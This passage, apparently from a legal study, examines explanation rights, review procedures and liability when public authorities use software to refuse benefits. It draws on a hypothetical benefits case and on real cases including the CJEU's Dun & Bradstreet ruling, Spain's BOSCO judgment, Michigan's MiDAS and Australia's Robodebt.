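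The best place for this notice is the application form, because the cleaner is unlikely to find it in a privacy policy. If the form explains that software will compare last month's wages with the limit, she may mention her back pay straight away.

### What the office must explain

The leading EU case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

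A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also thought the agency should list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the person scored, had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The scoring agency had to give one however complex its calculations were. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. The agency also had to explain why the score it had sent her differed from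 the one behind the refusal.

The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. An office can check an explanation by asking whether an applicant who has read it could name the fact or rule to dispute.

To meet this standard, the developer has to store the data and the software version behind each decision, and let officials rerun a case with one fact changed. This is easy when the decision depends on an income limit. When it depends on a score from a machine-learning model, many changes might alter the result, and some of them, such as being ten years older, are useless to the applicant.

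CK's case also dealt with trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance by a general rule. An organisation that considers part of an explanation secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. In the cleaner's case, the benefits office would have this duty, so it needs a contract that lets it obtain the material from the company.

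This protects applicants better than a blanket exception, but it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed CK an explanation, and the EU judgment came more than five years later.

### Two versions of the same refusal

National administrative law also requires reasons, including for many decisions in which an official took part. De Bellis asked experts about a hypothetical tax demand that included a penalty for fraud and gave no reason beyond the use of an algorithm. The taxpayer's income and tax payments had not changed from the year before. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain would annul the demand for lack of reasons. British courts would probably also find it unlawful, since fairness requires any reasons to be "proper, adequate and intelligible". In Germany and Estonia, the authority would be more likely to lose for lack of evidence.

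For the cleaner, suppose that the income limit is €1,400 a month and that she normally earns €500 from one job and €600 from the other. In February her second employer also paid her €2,400 for the previous four months, which brought her income to €3,500. The office could explain the refusal well or badly:

| Part of the letter | Poor | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "You do not meet the income conditions." | "Your income in February was €3,500. The limit is €1,400 (section 12)." |
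| Data | "We used information from official sources." | "The tax authority reported €500 from your first employer and €3,000 from your second." |
| Role of the software | "Digital tools supported this decision." | "Software compared your income with the limit and recommended refusal. An official then read your wage records and your letter." |
| Her comments | "We have considered your comments." | "You wrote that €2,400 was back pay. We counted it in February because our manual counts pay in the month it arrives." |
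| What would change the result | (missing) | "Without the back pay, your income would have been €1,100 and we would have granted the benefit." |
| Next step | "You may object within one month." | "You can object by 15 May online, by phone or by post. An official who had no part in this decision will look at your case." |

The adequate letter shows the cleaner that her dispute is with the manual and gives her the figures she needs, but it does not make the refusal right.

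The software can fill in most of the letter if the developer has stored the figures and the rule, but someone who has read her comments has to write the sentence about them.

### Article 86: an explanation when an official decides

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an authority bases on the output of a high-risk system, even if an official makes them. The person affected can ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and it does not cover software based entirely on written rules.

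De Bellis considers the taxpayer in her example unable to use Article 86, because the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk list. A benefits applicant may be able to use it, since the European Commission treats systems that flag fraudulent benefit claims as high-risk.

Article 86 is formally in force, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to uses such as benefits only from 2 December 2027. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act from 2 August 2026 with a list of exceptions, which includes the classification rules but not Article 86. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date.

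In practice, the right to an explanation under Article 86 begins on 2 December 2027, because Annex III makes a system high-risk only through the classification rules, which apply from that date. An applicant could argue that the right applies earlier because the Act already lists benefits systems in Annex III and Article 86 requires nothing more, but this is unlikely to succeed.

The duty to give explanations under Article 86 may begin later for older systems. An authority using a product that qualifies for the transitional period could argue that the duty does not apply until 2 August 2030. The authority would gain little from this argument where national law already requires it to give reasons.

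### Asking for a person

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision, but only when the decision is based on a contract or explicit consent. When a law authorises the decision, as is usual for public authorities, Article 22(2)(b) requires that law to contain suitable safeguards.

The cleaner should therefore look first at the statute that lets the office automate its decisions. The GDPR's preamble lists safeguards that should exist "in any case", including human intervention, a chance to comment, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, so a statute that left them out would be open to challenge.

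The UK gathers its safeguards in Article 22C. As Huq explains, people have the right to receive information about a solely automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If an official was meaningfully involved in the refusal, the cleaner has to rely on the ordinary objection and appeal procedure instead.

That procedure is often compulsory. De Bellis reports that taxpayers in France, Germany and the Netherlands must ask the tax authority to reconsider before they can go to court. In Spain, a request for review of a tax decision must refer briefly to the facts and the legal grounds. This would be reasonable if the refusal gave reasons, but someone who received the poor letter would have to guess what they were.

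### A second look that does not repeat the first

If an official reruns the software on the same data, the applicant will get the same refusal. The Dutch approach is more useful because the authority decides the case again, using the current facts. Dutch scholars also value objections as an early way to find errors in automated decisions. But the authority may use the review to improve its reasoning, so an applicant can lose again and receive only a better explanation of the refusal.

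For the benefits office, a real second look would include at least the following:

- **A new decision-maker.** An official who had no part in the refusal can replace it, and records a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation or the first official's reasons.
- **The original evidence.** This official reads the wage records and the cleaner's letter in full, not a summary, and phones her if something is unclear.
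- **A check of the data.** The official finds out what each figure represents. The tax authority's €3,000 is correct, but it covers five months' work.
- **A check of the rule.** The official compares the manual with the statute, and can depart from the manual or pass the case to someone who can.
- **An answer to her argument.** If the office still refuses, it explains why back pay counts as February income.

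Handling a challenge takes longer than an ordinary review. If 1,500 people a year challenge a decision and each case takes an hour, the office needs one full-time official for this work, which is modest for an office with 12 reviewers.

### Italy: an algorithm as an administrative act

If the review does not settle the matter, the cleaner can go to court. She can dispute the treatment of her back pay without seeing any code, because she knows from the adequate letter what the office did. A decision is harder to challenge if nobody outside the authority knows which rule the software applied. Courts in Italy and Spain have had to decide how much people may see in such cases.

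The Italian dispute arose after software assigned newly hired teachers to schools, in some cases far from home and against their stated preferences. The teachers could not find out how it had reached these results. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form. The court held that people must be able to learn who wrote it, how it was developed, which priorities it applied and which data it used, and that a court must be able to review all of this.

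The Council of State developed three requirements for automated decisions in judgments 8472 of December 2019 and 881 of February 2020. People must be able to find out about automated decisions that affect them and understand the logic. The algorithm must not make such decisions alone, which means that a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The algorithm also must not discriminate.

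The court also held that suppliers cannot rely on confidentiality, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. According to Ferrari Zumbini, French courts have taken a similar view where an algorithm affects individual rights. This approach is stricter on companies than the case-by-case weighing in CK's case.

For a developer, the hardest part may be writing the explanation that must accompany the formula. It must explain the code in terms of the legal rule it implements, so that a teacher or a judge can compare the two. This is easiest to write during development, when the people who interpreted the rule are still available.

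### BOSCO: the code behind an energy subsidy

The Spanish case concerned a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details into a government program called BOSCO, which checks whether the household qualifies and displays a green or red flag. The companies must follow the result. BOSCO gave a reason for a refusal only when it had been unable to complete the check. In November 2024, Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a company passes them on.

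In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, requested BOSCO's documentation and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO had kept eligible people from receiving the discount. It told the courts that widows had been mistakenly refused and that large families had been asked for consent the rules did not require. A legal commentary, *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), reports that configuration errors affected thousands of vulnerable people.

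In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* of 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court rejected the government's three main arguments against releasing the code.

The first was copyright. The court accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, but the state had created the program to perform a public task, not to compete in a market. A confidentiality agreement or a ban on other uses could address the risk of someone exploiting the code.

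The government also feared that attackers could use the code to access sensitive data, such as tax records or information about domestic violence. The court replied that disclosure increases this risk for any program, so if it were decisive, nobody could ever obtain source code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

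The government argued that BOSCO was only a tool, since courts could still judge whether each decision was lawful. But the reasons for BOSCO's decisions were in the code, and a mistake in the code would affect many people. The court concluded that a description of how the program worked was not enough to verify that it followed the law.

This is consistent with the EU Court's ruling that a formula does not explain a decision, because the two judgments concern people with different needs. The cleaner needs a few sentences about February, while an organisation such as Civio needs the code to check whether a program misapplies a rule to every widow. The Tribunal Supremo noted that the GDPR's duty to explain differs from a duty to provide source code.

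The judgment is most useful for challenging software like BOSCO, which was state-owned and applied written rules to a social benefit. A company that sells its program to 40 offices would have a stronger copyright argument against disclosure. If the system used a trained model to calculate scores, the source code alone would reveal little about why someone scored 80. An outside expert would also need the model and permission to test it.

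Developers of public software should expect outsiders to read their code. They can prepare by keeping passwords and personal data out of it, noting which legal provision each part applies, and storing old versions so that an expert can examine the version used to refuse a particular applicant.

The Civio foundation won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026.

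### People who never ask

All these rights depend on somebody using them. If 5% of the 900 people who were wrongly refused a benefit ask for a review, and the office corrects all of their cases, 45 people will receive the benefit and the other 855 will still go without it.

The people who most need the money may also be the least likely to object. Suppose half of the 900 have help from a union, an advice centre or a relative, and 20% of them object. The other half are without such help and may be ill or struggle with official letters, and only 2% of them object. The office then corrects 90 decisions in the first group and 9 in the second. If it also relies on objections to find faults in its software, it will hear about the problems of people who have help ten times as often.

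Like the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the office reverses is a poor measure of this problem. If those 99 corrections come from 1,500 requests, the reversal rate is 6.6%, and a manager might conclude that the software works well. The office can learn more by rereading a random sample of 1,000 unchallenged refusals. At 25 minutes each, this takes about 417 hours, and in this example it should uncover roughly 30 wrong refusals.

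The objection is a good reason not to rely on review on request as the main protection against wrong refusals. It is a weaker argument against offering review at all, partly because the way an office handles refusals can discourage people from objecting. A widow whom BOSCO wrongly refused received no reasons, so she could not easily tell that she had anything to contest. Clear letters and the option to object by phone should help, although some people still won't ask for a review.

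The office's response to a successful objection matters even more. If the office also changes the income rule and reopens the other refusals based on back pay, the cleaner's objection helps people who never opened their letters.

Organisations can also act for people who do not complain. A foundation brought the BOSCO case, rather than a refused applicant, and it had the staff and patience to pursue it for almost seven years. De Bellis finds that legal systems differ on whether an association may challenge an algorithm in court. Where it may not, the association first has to find a refused applicant willing to sue.

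## Working out who answers for a wrong decision

If the cleaner wins in court, the judge sets her refusal aside and the benefits office has to decide again. She may still have spent months without the money and borrowed to pay her rent, and the office may want the software company to bear some of the cost. A legal system can make someone answer for a wrong decision in four ways:

| Consequence | Authority | Official | Developer |
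|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | Loses its decision and must usually decide again | Not affected | Not affected directly |
| Compensation | Usually the one that pays | Seldom pays in person, and often only after intent or gross negligence | May owe the authority under the contract, and sometimes the citizen |
| Fines | Only where national law allows fines against public bodies | Rarely | Yes, for example under the AI Act |
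| Discipline or criminal liability | Rarely | Yes | Its staff only in unusual systems such as Finland's |

Annulment is the easiest to obtain, because the cleaner only has to show that the decision was unlawful, not who made the mistake. Compensation usually requires more, such as proof of a loss and, in many countries, of fault. Discipline and criminal penalties depend on what one person did or knew, which is hard to establish when designers, managers and reviewers each contributed a little.

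Fines go to the state, so they don't help her pay her rent. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, criticizes the Act for this.

### Why the authority stays liable

Ferrari Zumbini finds broad agreement among the countries compared that an automated decision belongs to the authority that issues it. Courts treat an algorithm's error as an administrative error, which can lead to annulment or compensation. Spain's Law 40/2015 attributes such acts to the authority even if no official took part. Austria's federal tax law treats a decision as approved because it comes from the authority's own computer system. In Estonia, the authority also answers for the software settings it chooses, and choosing a system that is too opaque or unreliable can itself be a breach of official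 duty.

This is reasonable because the law gave the office the power to refuse benefits, and the office chose the software. The cleaner did not choose the company, has no contract with it and may not know its name.

The drawback is that taxpayers may pay for a mistake the authority could not have found. But the authority can negotiate with the developer beforehand, which the cleaner cannot do.

Her claim for compensation will usually rest on national law on the liability of public bodies. If the office unlawfully automated the refusal, she may also have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers both financial loss and non-financial harm such as distress. She would have to prove that the breach caused the harm. She would normally bring this claim against the office, because it decides why and how to use her data.

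### What the office can recover by contract

According to Ferrari Zumbini, standard clauses in the Netherlands confirm that the public buyer keeps ultimate responsibility, while tender documents often require the supplier to be transparent, provide documentation and allow for human intervention. The contract must separately set how much the supplier pays when something goes wrong, because such clauses do not settle it.

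Suppose the benefits office discovers after a year that the company's software has mistaken back pay for regular income in 300 refusals. The office pays each applicant an average of €2,400 in arrears, or €720,000 in total. It will find it hard to claim this sum from the company, because it owed the benefits anyway. Its additional losses might look like this:

- €25,000 in staff time for finding and reopening the cases
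- €25,000 in court costs
- €150,000 in compensation, at €500 per person

If the contract limits the company's liability to one year's licence fee of €120,000, the office bears the other €80,000 of a €200,000 loss. The office could ask for a higher limit, or for no limit where the company knew about the fault and said nothing. It should also require the company to have insurance, since a small company that goes bankrupt may be unable to pay.

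If the software instead overpays 1,700 people by €60 a month, the office loses about €1.2 million in a year and may be unable or unwilling to reclaim it from the recipients. The office therefore has more to gain financially from proving that the software was too generous than that it was too harsh. A contract can partly correct this by setting a sum that the company owes for every wrongful refusal its software causes.

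These clauses help the office only if it can prove whose mistake it was. If the office told the company to count last month's pay, the company delivered what the office ordered. If the office only asked for software that "complies with the law", it has a better claim, but the two sides may argue about what the statute meant. Signed instructions like those Galicia requires would show whose mistake it was.

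### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without having a contract with it or proving fault. The EU's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, Directive 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. AI developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

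According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring them under the new rules.

National laws have to put the directive into effect. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria was late, and its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so until Austria passes its law, claimants there depend on how broadly courts can interpret the old one.

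The main obstacle for the cleaner is that the directive covers only certain losses. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. A wrongly refused benefit is a purely financial loss, so she has no claim against the company for it.

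If the refusal led to depression diagnosed by a doctor, she could try to claim for therapy, lost earnings and, where national law allows it, her suffering. She would still have to prove that the software was defective. Under the directive, the test is whether the software lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, not whether it is fit for use. A court might well decide that a program that miscalculates income is bad software but not unsafe. The argument that it is unsafe would be stronger if the developer knew that wrong refusals could leave seriously ill people without money for food.

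Other parts of the directive would help an applicant who gets past these obstacles:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. A product without legally required logging can fall under this rule.
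- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.
- The company cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it cannot reduce that liability by blaming a third party, such as a careless reviewer.

Companies can rebut these presumptions. They can also escape liability by proving, for example, that the defect resulted from complying with the law or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Claimants normally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market.

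An authority that writes its own software could count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use. But the directive applies only to commercial activity. Its preamble includes products made for publicly funded services, which might cover software for a public hospital, but it is doubtful whether deciding on benefits is a commercial activity.

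### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims outside product liability. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October.

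The Commission blames the member states. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Socialists and Greens want the Commission to bring the proposal back, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, says the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

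The Commission's answer is weak for someone like the cleaner, because the AI Act does not compensate her and the product liability rules exclude her loss. But the withdrawn directive would have helped her only with evidence, and she would still have needed a national law that allowed claims for purely financial loss. French law is fairly open to such claims if someone was at fault, whereas German law allows them only in limited situations. Two people who receive the same refusal from the same software, one in France and one in Germany, can therefore have different claims against its developer.

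### Michigan: false accusations of fraud

In 2011 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, was meant to decide as much of each claim as possible automatically. MiDAS used logic trees to identify fraud, according to the federal appeal judgment in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). If someone did not return a questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the system determined that the person had committed fraud.

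Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible and had deliberately misled it, and demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested online before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

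Many other people had cases like his. When the agency reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, it reversed 93% of them.

Bauserman and others sued the state for violating their right to due process, which includes proper notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes someone's property. The case continued after they got the money back because they also wanted damages. The agency argued that they had sued too late and should have used the ordinary process for appealing benefit decisions.

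In July 2022 the court ruled against the agency by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy here because the claimants were challenging how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property. The state can also be liable for what its agents do outside any official policy. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages in this case.

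According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the ruling allowed about 40,000 people to sue. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle the class action for $20 million.

The claims against individuals were less successful. Four residents sued two of the agency's supervisors, among others, in federal court. Ferguson (2023), in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*, reports that the appeal judges sharply criticised the system but held, in a split decision, that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury.

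The residents also sued the private contractors, and two of them, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were still parties when the case reached the Sixth Circuit. Contractors are harder to sue than the state. The duty to give notice and a hearing binds the government, so the residents had to show that a private company had acted on the government's behalf. A vendor can argue that it only wrote the software and that the agency decided to seize people's money. The state paid the $20 million in the class action.

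### Robodebt: an average that created debts

In Australia, a person's unemployment benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. From 2015, the government's Robodebt scheme checked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from the tax office, dividing it evenly across the year's fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The cleaner's office makes the opposite mistake by looking at a single month, so a fixed period of any length will be wrong for some people with irregular pay.

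Before Robodebt, officials also compared tax and benefit records, but they investigated discrepancies, for example by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt largely removed this step and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Sheehy and Ng write in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that recipients did not know the process was automated and assumed that people had checked the figures. The scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 450,000 people. Some lost their homes or became severely mentally ill, and some took their own lives.

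All four forms of answering played some part in what followed, except fines:

1. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later cancelled or refunded such debts.
2. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, on top of about A$750 million in refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.
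3. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several people to other bodies for possible action. In 2024 the public service's own investigation found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached its code of conduct.

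Compensation came years after the harm, and each person received little from the first settlement. The Royal Commission traced who had known about the legal doubts and who had failed to act on them, which the court cases had not done. Without that work, only the staff who processed the notices might have been disciplined.

Robodebt also shows the limits of blaming software, because the program carried out the averaging that the government wanted. The EU's new product liability rules cover death and psychological illness, but a developer that had built such a program to order could argue that the policy caused the harm.

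### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the technology's reputation is protected at the expense of its operator.

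One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators. Another example is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. In both cases the operators made mistakes, but the design had made those mistakes more likely.

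A benefits reviewer can end up in the same position. The screen shows February's income and a recommended refusal, the reviewer has four minutes to decide, and the refusal carries the reviewer's name. If the refusal is wrong, the office can truthfully say that a trained official approved it.

Italy's rule that the human decision-maker "remains solely responsible" seems to invite this. Ferrari Zumbini reads the rule more favourably, as a guarantee that a natural person always answers for the decision and as part of a wider trend towards making authorities responsible for how they choose, configure and monitor their systems. The rule does prevent officials from blaming the computer. But "solely" fits badly with that wider responsibility, because the official who signs a decision usually didn't choose or configure the system.

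The rule is probably less harsh in practice than it sounds. Article 28 of Italy's constitution makes officials liable for violating people's rights but extends civil liability to the state, so a wrongly refused applicant can still claim from the authority. To recover its losses from an official, the state generally has to prove intent or gross negligence. An official who missed one document in a four-minute review would be unlikely to meet that standard. Officials remain more exposed to discipline and a damaged reputation, and fear of these may be enough to make a reviewer sign whatever seems safest.

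The two scandals do not fit Elish's pattern very well. MiDAS made many of its decisions without any reviewer who could take the blame, and the most prominent findings after Robodebt concerned senior officials. One explanation is that a crumple zone needs a person between the system and the citizen, and both schemes had largely removed that person. If so, adding a reviewer to a bad system protects its designers and managers as well as the applicants. Elish's argument rests on a few well-studied accidents, so it identifies a risk but does not show how common it is.

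Finland requires a record of who approved an automated process. This is a better model than Italy's rule because an investigator can start with that person when a rule in the process is wrong.

### Three faults in the benefits office

In these three invented cases, the benefits office buys a new system in 2028, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, and something different goes wrong each time. National law could change some of the answers.

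**A defective model.** An update to the risk score counts wages twice for people with two employers. The reviewer sees only the score, accepts it and refuses the cleaner. A court can annul the refusal because it rests on a wrong fact, and the office pays any compensation for the lost months. The company owes her compensation under the product liability rules only if she suffers a harm they cover. The office can claim its extra costs from the company if the contract promised correct calculations or proper tests of each update. A regulator could fine the company if it had neglected its duties on testing or data, but one wrong score does not prove neglect. There is no reason to discipline the reviewer, since nothing on the screen contradicted the score. A manager who had known about the fault for a month and left the system on would bear much more responsibility.

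The second fault is **use outside the instructions**. The company supplies a score for deciding which files need an experienced official, and its manual warns against using the score to judge eligibility. The office is short of staff and starts refusing everyone who scores above 80. It will have to defend those refusals and pay any compensation, with little chance of recovering the money from the company. It may also have taken on the developer's duties under the AI Act by changing the system's purpose. Any discipline should fall on whoever introduced the threshold, because the reviewers were following an instruction.

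The warning in the manual does not fully protect the company. Under product liability rules, a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, and manufacturers must take foreseeable misuse into account, including mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. If the company's sales staff had demonstrated the threshold to the office, the office would have a good argument that the company should share the cost.

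**A reviewer who ignores a document.** The cleaner's letter about her back pay is in the file but, according to the log, the reviewer never opened it. This is the simplest case for annulment, because the office invited her to comment and then did not consider what she wrote. The office is liable for any compensation. The company normally is not, unless the screen hid the letter behind three menus, or the company's summary tool left out the back pay and the contract had promised reliable summaries.

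Whether the office should discipline the reviewer depends on the reviewer's working conditions. A reviewer who had 25 minutes for a file and closed it after two has neglected a duty, but one who had only four minutes has done roughly what the office planned for. A seeded-error test would help to distinguish the two cases. If the whole team misses most letters, the office needs to change the caseload or the screen, and punishing one person will not help the next applicant.

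The original refusal in the cleaner's case involved none of these faults. The software applied the income rule correctly, the office used it as intended, and the reviewer may have read her letter and followed the manual. A court can still annul the refusal if the manual's interpretation of the statute was wrong, and the office has to answer for that error. Whether anyone answers personally depends on whether the office recorded who decided that "income" means last month's pay.

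## Choosing between human review and other safeguards

Even a careful reviewer cannot change the manual that led to the refusal of the cleaner's application. Human review is only one way to protect applicants, and authorities have to decide how much of their resources to give it. The benefits office planned 17,500 hours a year for reading files, and it could use some of that time to test the software, phone applicants or correct the manual.

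Legal scholars have proposed four approaches. A law can reserve certain decisions for people, however good the software is. It can require the authority to prove in public that its whole arrangement works. It can keep a person in the process but define exactly what that person's role is. Or it can let a system decide wherever tests show that the system outperforms officials.

### Reserving some decisions for people

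In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), Juli Ponce Solé calls for a "reservation of humanity", under which no system would make a discretionary decision entirely by itself. Ponce Solé compares this with the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their protected position helps them resist outside pressure.

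For software that applies written rules, the argument rests on the purpose of discretion, which a legislature grants so that somebody will consider the individual case. An authority that settles every case in advance breaches its duty to consider each one. English courts say that an official with discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court annulled part of a decree on medicine prices for a similar reason. The law allowed for judgement in reviewing certain prices, but the decree replaced it with an automatic calculation based on a single parameter.

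Learned systems do not follow rules written in advance, so Ponce Solé adds an argument about empathy, the ability to understand and respond to other people's difficulties. The right to good administration requires an authority to weigh every relevant fact, which can include an applicant's poverty, disability or honest mistake. Software can imitate empathy, but it does not fall ill, grow old or die, so on this view it cannot put itself in the applicant's place. Ponce Solé also thinks that machines cannot reason abductively, that is, guess the probable explanation for something odd. For example, an official who sees five months' pay in February might guess that it includes arrears.

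The authority must also give reasons, which an opaque model cannot supply, and hear the applicant before an unfavourable decision. Ponce Solé concludes that if the law requires a hearing, a person has to consider what the applicant says, even when the decision involves no discretion. In the benefits office, this would require an official to take part in every refusal but leave most approvals to the software. *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (Ponce Solé, 2025) applies the point to the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. Its rules provide for reasons and an appeal after a refusal but no hearing beforehand, which Ponce Solé considers a breach of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

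Spanish scholars disagree about automating discretion. Gamero, whom Ponce Solé quotes, sees no objection to it in principle, because an authority can adapt to circumstances through the system's design.

A bigger difficulty is that officials often show little empathy. One Dutch grants official judged a student by his car, and Polish job counsellors had about five minutes per interview. Ponce Solé accepts that people differ in empathy but argues that nearly everyone has the capacity for it and can train it. That may be true, but the cleaner needs an official who uses that capacity. If reviewers get four minutes per file and no contact with applicants, a reservation of humanity guarantees her very little.

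Empathy is a good reason to reserve a decision for officials only if the authority also arranges for them to hear the applicant and gives them time to respond. Officials must consider the individual case, listen and give reasons whether or not they are kind, so even an unsympathetic official has to answer the cleaner's point about back pay.

Another defence of human judgement rests on legitimacy rather than empathy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose work the law review site Jotwell discusses, argue that judgement in a liberal democracy needs "role-reversibility", which means roughly that people who judge others must be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. An official who refuses a benefit today may have to apply for one next year, which is not true of software. This argument does not show that the official will decide correctly.

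Ponce Solé would let AI support any decision that an official makes, so the reservation has the same gap as the national bans on automation. The reservation also depends on the state of the technology in 2023, which Ponce Solé did not expect to change in the short or medium term. A legislature that adopts the reservation should set a date for reconsidering it.

### Making the authority prove its case first

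Ben Green thinks lawmakers already expect too much of the people involved in automated decisions. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

One of the two flaws Green found in policies requiring human oversight is that the evidence does not support them, because people are bad at judging an algorithm's output and often override it wrongly. An authority usually buys software because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, then asks the same staff to check those predictions, which is harder than making their own. Yet none of the policies required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the system.

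The other flaw is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score used in sentencing but allowed it because judges could disregard it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be good if it is. Oversight also shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

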